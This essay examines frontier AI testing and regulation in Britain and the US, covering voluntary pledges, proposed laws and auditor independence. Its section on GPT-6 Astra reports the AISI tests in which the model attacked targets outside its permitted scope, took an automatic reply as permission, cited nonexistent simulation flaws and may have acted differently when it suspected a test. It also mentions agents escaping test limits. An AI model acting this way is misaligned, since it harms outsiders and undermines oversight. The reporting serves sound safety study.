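The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The MPs call AISI's work invaluable but point out that it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. This doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs identify ten gaps in the British framework:

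1. definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
2. statutory powers to get access to models
3. independent verification of safety claims
4. controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
5. evidence of safety before release
6. mandatory incident reporting
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. liability and redress
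10. protection for whistleblowers

Several of these depend on each other. Statutory access would let AISI test a model against its maker's wishes, but the company could still ignore the result if AISI had no power to halt deployment. That power would be hard to use fairly without the first item, because a company could reasonably ask what standard its model had failed to meet.

The Committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and it doesn't propose that testers should set that standard.

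### Would a testing law cost Britain access to foreign models?

In September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One was independent verification, meaning that outside experts could check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. Burnham quoted a letter from AISI, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

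Five days later Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar. Arab News' *British spy chief warns of AI’s ‘catastrophic risks’ and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports her concern about rogue actors who use AI to target infrastructure. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and that she wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines.

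Metreweli contrasted worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, with AISI's annual funding of £80 million. The ratio, at least 25,000 to one, probably exaggerates the shortfall, because much of the £2 trillion presumably pays for chips and data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British testing law the next day on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. According to Business Quarter, he argued that companies in the United States and China do most frontier development, so a law passed by Britain alone would do little to restrain it and could leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The government would rather seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027.

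Reynolds is right that Britain has limited leverage. The Committee also notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a company that expected a long delay in Britain might launch elsewhere first.

How much Britain could lose depends on what the law would require. OpenAI and Anthropic already let AISI test their models, so a legal duty to do so would change little for them, and they would have little reason to give up a profitable market to avoid it. A power to delay releases would be a much greater burden, and Reynolds' warning is more convincing against a law of that kind. But Metreweli was asking for access. Her proposal could also form part of the international agreement that Reynolds wants. The main disagreement would then be over whether Britain should wait for other countries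 to agree.

Europe should soon provide better evidence on this. If companies start delaying or withholding launches in the EU and blame the Commission's new powers, Reynolds' fear will look more reasonable. If they keep launching there as before, it will be harder to argue that a light duty to give testers access would drive them out of Britain, even allowing for Britain's smaller size.

Metreweli's proposal also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI doesn't need permission to test one after release, but by then nobody can recall the copies. AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Early access would therefore be especially valuable for open-weight models, but it would also be especially hard to enforce, because a foreign developer that does no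 business in Britain has little reason to obey a British rule.

### What happened after the GPT-6 Astra tests

One finding from AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can be traced to its consequences. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to work with government agencies to test the model.

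AISI put Astra through simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge stated which targets were permitted. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. The testers wanted to see whether the model would attack outsiders to win, particularly through supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. No real person or system was at risk, because other AI models simulated everything Astra dealt with.

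The first results appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model on 3 September. Astra misbehaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it misbehaved in 2 of 500.

AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. By then the testers had made the simulation more realistic. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver harmful code, the most serious stage, in 29 per cent of runs. The figure was 6 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which the testers ran on fewer scenarios.

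The 29 per cent figure does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary hacking tasks. AISI designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour and turned off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block hacking. Those safeguards would probably have stopped much of it. But some runs ended while the model was still trying, so the true rate for these scenarios may be higher. The comparison with Sol is more informative than the 29 per cent figure because the gap is much too wide to be due to chance.

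Astra might also have attacked because it thought the targets were fake. This possibility came up often in its written reasoning, apparently more often than in that of earlier models. If that were the whole explanation, making the simulation more realistic should have lowered the attack rate, but the rate rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The rise only hints that something else contributed, because AISI changed several things at once, including how long the simulation could run. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have caused some of the attacks, but they remain concerned because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and sometimes cited mistakes in the simulation that didn't exist.

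In the ten scenarios that caused the most trouble, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it took this as permission.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its summary of the launch, gives a different impression. Its list of the seven "most important things to know" about Astra's safety omits AISI's result, and the third item describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had some evidence for this. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

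Both findings may be correct, since a model could behave better than its predecessor on everyday coding and worse when stuck on a hard hacking challenge. Socket, a company that sells software security, draws a similar conclusion in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It accepts that Astra did better in the settings OpenAI tested, but not that the model will reliably respect limits everywhere.

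OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's early results in the system card, since they contradicted its main message. It also launched Astra with a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. But OpenAI attributes that system to its experience of using Astra internally, and doesn't connect it with AISI's tests. The card's list of changes runs to 29 September and includes no response to AISI's fuller report, published on 28 September. The 29 September entry adds a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

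With blocking and monitoring in place, those agents may be safe enough, but an outsider can't tell from AISI's tests how often Astra gets through such an attack with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. The British authorities had no power to make OpenAI find out or wait.

Politicians and regulators seem to have paid more attention to real incidents than to the simulated warning. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the AI minister dated the day after Astra's release, first raised the escape of several OpenAI agents from their test limits in July. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's summary also cites agents that broke out of tests and got into government systems. The European Commission also plans to investigate such escapes.

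AISI's report was still useful to anyone who runs Astra. In the ten hardest scenarios, the testers added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A company that uses Astra to test its own security could add that sentence without waiting for OpenAI or a regulator.

### Should testers have powers of their own?

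AISI may have learned as much as it did because it couldn't punish OpenAI. The company gave it a version of Astra without the hacking safeguards and let it read the model's full reasoning. A company is more likely to hand over material like this if the worst it can expect is an embarrassing report. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on only two. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

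This comparison has limits. OpenAI may have been more open with AISI because AISI is part of a government or knows how to handle dangerous material. Cooperation is also voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide can refuse to take part.

Even cooperative companies may withhold information. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Yellow's news article *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes a different problem, in which AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours but could not check OpenAI's fix because of a configuration fault. The fault may have been an honest mistake, but a tester with a legal right of access could have insisted on a working version.

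The Astra report is evidence that a tester can depend on companies' goodwill without softening its criticism, at least in AISI's case. In it, AISI announced that OpenAI's newest model performed unsanctioned attacks in simulations, even though AISI still relied on OpenAI for access to the next model.

Candour helps much less when the tester and the company disagree. AISI and OpenAI each had real evidence about whether Astra stays within its limits, but OpenAI, which had the most to gain from the release, decided what to do.

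But a regulator with the power to stop the release could also have made a mistake. The available result on 3 September was the 12 per cent from the less realistic simulation, with the safeguards off. If a regulator had blocked Astra because of that result, OpenAI's customers would have kept using Sol, which did worse in the company's simulation of everyday coding. Demanding one more test, with the safeguards on, would have been easier to justify than a ban.

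The tester doesn't need to have the power to make such a demand. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, without assigning blame. It can't ground an aircraft, but the Civil Aviation Authority can. An organisation that receives a safety recommendation from the investigators has to tell them, normally within 90 days, what it will do about it.

AISI could work in a similar way if the law gave it access to models, required companies to answer its findings, and let a separate regulator act when an answer was poor. Companies might become somewhat more guarded, knowing that a regulator was reading. But AISI already publishes many of its findings, so the change would be smaller than if AISI itself could fine them. Under a 90-day rule, OpenAI would have had until late December 2026 to say whether Astra still attacks outsiders with its safeguards on.

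## Do voluntary testing pledges delay regulation or prepare it?

Britain and the United States rely on companies' promises to let officials test new models. Some critics suspect that these promises give lawmakers a reason to put off binding rules.

The most direct evidence that pledges delay regulation would be a politician citing one when rejecting a bill, although the reasons politicians give aren't always their real ones. It is harder to show that laws come later or are weaker where companies have made pledges, because the same few companies make much the same promises everywhere. Some companies sign a pledge and then lobby against a law that would require the same thing, which suggests at least that they want to remain free to stop.

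### The 2023 commitments and what followed

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The first was to have both insiders and outsiders red team new models for misuse, threats to national security and social harms such as discrimination. The companies also promised to guard their models' parameters against theft and to publish reports on what each model could and couldn't do. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the best then available. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced as another "major voluntary commitment".

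The document set no penalties, and the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House said at the time that it was also preparing an executive order. That order later required developers to report red-team results, so the pledge didn't stop the Biden administration from imposing a duty. Trump later revoked the order for reasons that had little to do with the pledges.

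*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how well they had kept their pledges, judging by what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was bad, since a careful company might publish little that could help a thief. But the public had no other way to check, because nobody had a right to inspect the companies' security.

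Some companies that made voluntary testing pledges opposed laws that would have made similar promises binding. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors. The governor vetoed it, and his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The lobbying may have influenced him, but he didn't argue that the pledges made the bill unnecessary.

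In a March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the government access to their models and knowledge, and in return would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This was a clear attempt to replace regulation with voluntary cooperation, but it didn't work, at least at first. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI laws since.

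California's SB 53 also shows how a pledge can become law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would hold a model back. SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory the following year. Anthropic endorsed the bill, partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did.

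That is good evidence that pledges can prepare regulation, but it also suggests how they might weaken it. A legislature that copies what companies already do will meet less resistance than one that asks for more, so the law can start from the voluntary practice and go no further. SB 53 has no equivalent of the compulsory outside audits in SB 1047. The veto probably explains this better than the Seoul promises do, since legislators knew the governor had rejected the stronger version.

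### The Accord of September 2026

Washington returned to pledges on 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The White House also calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that a company should set up:

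1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop the model from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
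4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness of the 2023 commitments, which is that a red team's report can easily get stuck with a manager who wants to release the product. Under the Accord, directors would hear about it too. The Accord is narrower in other respects. The companies that made the 2023 commitments promised to test for discrimination, while the dangers in Mascellino's account all concern security or control. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but aren't among the Accord's six signatories, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

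The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about its safety practices, but the Accord's terms are so general that deception would be hard to prove.

The 2026 pledge does leave room for a law. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the signatories agreed that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That is more tentative than the companies' position in 2023, when they treated regulation as the eventual replacement for their promises.

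People at the White House that day disagreed about what they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed to reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done. The Accord will have displaced regulation if Sacks's view prevails in Washington, but it may turn out to be a first draft of regulation if Amodei's does.

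The Accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

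These dates make the promises easier to check. A journalist can ask on 1 January which auditor Meta has hired, and it would be awkward for Meta to have no answer. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could keep its December promise just by signing a contract. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because an auditor needs a standard to check against and the companies don't need to have one until a month after they hire the auditor.

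### The bill that failed the same day

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some testing compulsory. According to Roll Call, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

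Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure in which a single senator can block a bill by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, did so. He gave several reasons:

- The bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards for advanced AI must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws.
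- Congress shouldn't legislate on AI hastily or without both parties.

Cruz also described AI as a race with China. He said he shared the concern about safety and was working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on a bill about catastrophic risks.

None of these reasons depends on the Accord, and the White House didn't release its text until later that day, though Cruz may have known what was coming. The bill didn't yet have a number, and requests for unanimous consent on disputed subjects usually fail, so this request would probably have failed even if the executives had stayed at home. The timing alone doesn't show that one event caused the other.

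Congress was also deadlocked well before the signing, so the Accord can't have caused the deadlock. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation and that agreement was elusive. On the morning of the 29th, before the executives' lunch, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

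Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, provides much better evidence of displacement. He has great influence over which bills get a vote, and he pushed back on calls for regulation after the White House meeting. When asked about legislation, he didn't commit to any and talked instead about the industry's "statement of principles", with its strong internal controls and layers of internal and external review. This is very close to the first kind of evidence, a politician who answers a call for law by pointing to a pledge. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

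But even without the Accord, Johnson would probably have found another reason to hold back, given the president's views. The pledge may instead have made inaction easier to defend. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). With an election five weeks away, a politician who opposed regulation needed something to offer these voters and could point to the Accord.

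Money is one rival explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports. Nobody has shown that the donation changed any policy, but a lawmaker who wanted to please the industry could have done so without a pledge.

Other events in 2026 count against the idea that voluntary testing displaces regulation. In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Days later, six members of the House from both parties released a 269-page draft AI bill, according to ArcaMax. In July, Warner introduced a bill requiring the government to test the most advanced models before release, though it left incident reporting voluntary (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*). In August, he and four colleagues sent a letter complaining about the voluntary reviews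 (summarised in Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). By September, his bill also made incident reporting compulsory. The voluntary scheme hadn't reassured him, and he could cite its faults to argue for a law.

The pledges therefore seem to have reassured mainly politicians who already opposed regulation. They would still have done harm if they kept a few undecided members of Congress from supporting a bill, but nobody has yet identified such a member.

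### Do pledges produce better laws?

The best argument for starting with voluntary testing is that lawmakers don't yet know what to require. In a Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues defend California's approach of trusting companies and then checking, and argue that evidence from SB 53 can help federal lawmakers write a sensible law. They also want California to go beyond SB 53 by strengthening the organisations that evaluate models, making sure the government hears about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

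(One member of the report's writing group has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, while another of its writers now works for the California office that receives incident reports. This is no reason to dismiss the argument, but readers should know that companies and regulators recruit from the same small group.)

On the day of the Accord, Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, described a similar sequence for pledges. He wanted companies to work out which self-imposed rules they could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification, and legislators to learn from the result. This approach has considerable merit. The drafters of Europe's Code of Practice could hardly have chosen a sensible testing period if nobody had ever tested a frontier model. The outside evaluators whom a law would rely on also learned their trade through voluntary exercises.

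But Carnegie's argument is about a law that makes companies disclose their evidence. Under the Accord, companies promise to be audited but don't have to publish the findings. If the reports stay private, lawmakers will learn little from them, and a later Congress could have as little evidence as this one.

Defenders of pledges can also point out that the companies have been asking for regulation. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for it. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the three men agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but differed on Washington's role. By mid-September the obstacle appeared to be the politicians, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence". This is hard to square with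 the simple view that companies use pledges to hold off eager legislators, but the calls for regulation may still be strategic, since a chief executive can safely call for a law that seems unlikely to pass. The way to tell is to look at what each proposal would make the companies do.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before release. FINRA is private and industry-funded, but federal law requires most brokers to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government commission oversees it. An AI body with the same legal backing could be a strict regulator. Without that backing, membership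 would be voluntary and a company that disliked a test result could leave, so companies would be bound to very little until Congress acted.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Elon Musk wanted the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models. Competitors would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and OpenAI seems unlikely to hand an unreleased model to a Chinese rival.

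### What the FRONTIER Act would require

OpenAI went further in September, when it backed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with support from both parties. The bill would impose duties that grow with the size of the company.

A "large" frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the past three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, hire a third party each year to audit whether it had done so, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These provisions resemble the law in Illinois.

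"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier would have to report weak commitments even if the company had kept them, which an auditor under the Illinois law need not do. It would issue a report at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain in writing how it would carry out any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that plan was adequate. The regulator would see the results, and the public would see a redacted version.

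The bill would require each verifier to submit its methods to the department for approval and keep them up to date, rather than setting a fixed list of tests. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. This seems sensible in a field where last year's test may no longer work.

Breaking these rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that had only just become "very large" might have revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, so refusing to let a verifier in for a year could cost it $365 million, more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same fine would be less than 1 per cent of revenue.

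The bill would mostly fine companies for obstructing the process, by failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or ignoring its recommendations. It doesn't clearly provide a fine for a company that responds on time with a plan the verifier considers inadequate, although the department could write rules on when fixes are compulsory. The strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, development or even use inside the company if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

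The bill also sets a standard for acceptable risk, which is rare. Safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This at least lets Congress choose the standard, but the choice is debatable because a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a considerable risk of disaster, even if the people who would be harmed aren't the ones who would benefit.

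The bill covers much the same narrow range of catastrophic risks as California's law. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

OpenAI's support for all this counts against the idea that it uses testing only to avoid regulation. The heaviest duties would fall on OpenAI and a few others, so it can't be trying just to burden smaller rivals. It may well prefer a single federal law to several different state ones, and the draft that the bill's lead sponsors released in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. That preference is compatible with wanting safer models.

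The table compares the pledges and proposals by what they would make a company do.

| Pledge or proposal | What companies would do | Who would check | If a company refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Red team models inside and outside the company | Nobody with a right to inspect | No penalty |
| 2026 Accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | An outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty |
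| Hassabis's standards body | Submit models for testing before release | The new body | Depends on whether a law makes companies join |
| Warner's bill | Give access 45 days before release, keep a safety plan, report incidents | A board in the Commerce Department | The standards would be enforceable |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework and pass audits; the largest would also need a licensed verifier | Auditors, verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day, or suspension in an emergency |

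Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot flaws but can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as common standards for measurement and a duty for companies to fix the flaws found. Only the two bills would provide such tools, and even the FRONTIER Act only partly provides the duty to fix flaws.

Others think self-regulation might be enough with better standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he adds that it leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. If he is right, delaying regulation would do little harm. An older industry offers some evidence on whether an industry will control its own risks without penalties.

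### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry faced public anger and the prospect of much stricter laws. A few years later its trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes covering areas such as pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Companies had to sign up to stay in the association, but in the early years no outsider checked their compliance, and the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

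Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Using data on several thousand American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, they weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect for a plant of its size and line of business. They then asked whether members' plants improved faster on this measure than those of companies outside the programme.

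The chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but members of Responsible Care, its voluntary programme, improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

The study can't show that joining made companies worse, because companies weren't assigned to the programme at random. Members tended to be larger and more polluting than non-members, so they might have improved slowly even if they hadn't joined. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to allow for such differences and still found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable ones. Both studies relied on companies' self-reported emissions.

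The comparison with AI is imperfect too. The Accord provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in those years, and journalists can watch six famous companies more easily than more than a hundred chemical manufacturers. But AI companies are racing to release new models, so they may be more tempted to skimp on testing.

King and Lenox measured pollution, not legislation, so their result bears on whether pledges are sufficient but provides little evidence about whether they delay laws. Pledges may not have to delay laws, since Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, soon after Responsible Care began, and added controls on 189 toxic air pollutants.

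Congress had also passed a law in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal, that required factories to report their toxic emissions every year. King and Lenox got their data from those reports. Without the law, nobody outside the industry could have checked its claim that Responsible Care was a success. No comparable national record exists for AI companies' safety failures. To know in five years whether the Accord worked, Congress would need to make companies, including those that didn't sign, report their incidents and test results in a common form now.

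## Does it matter who chooses and pays the testers?

Companies that signed the White House Accord hire their own auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to do the same from 2028. This is normal in other industries too, so auditors usually depend on the companies they check for income.

Suppose the supplier of a city's SNAP chatbot hires a red team, which reports that the bot leaks applicants' addresses. The supplier may lose its contract with the city, and next year it can hire a more lenient team. The testers know this before they start. They can please the client without lying, by spending less time on the attack most likely to work or by describing a serious leak as minor.

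The supplier can also get a mild report from honest testers by keeping the database of real applicants out of the test, allowing a week instead of a month, and reserving the right to approve anything the testers publish. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI companies agree on such terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the companies can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published.

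A company that needs to convince sceptical customers, however, has a reason to hire strict testers, because a clean report from a firm known for whitewashing won't convince them. But if a law merely requires a report, a lenient tester's report will do. It is unclear how these pressures balance out in AI red teaming, but economists have measured the result for pollution auditors in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

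Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could disqualify those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

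*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that the regulator agreed to. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers assigned about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
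| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who rechecked the readings | Nobody, as far as auditors knew | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

The colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if their readings were among the closest to the colleges' readings, and 35,000 if they were in the least accurate quarter of auditors.

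Near the end of the trial, the researchers rechecked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the researchers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They apparently did this even for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a reading cost less than taking one.

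The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants covered by the new contracts. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Roughly six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. A few very dirty plants in the old system raise this estimate considerably, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings nearly halves it.

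Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave only the worst polluters much to fear from an honest audit. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

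The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, because reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and without random assignment they would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors in a longer one. The new system is very roughly estimated to have cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

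Gujarat eventually adopted most of it. The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but didn't put them into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the officials can choose who audits which plant.

### What carries over to AI

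An AI company can reward or punish its testers even when it doesn't pay them. Evaluators want to work with the company again, and one that takes no fee, such as AISI, still needs the company's permission to get early access to its next model.

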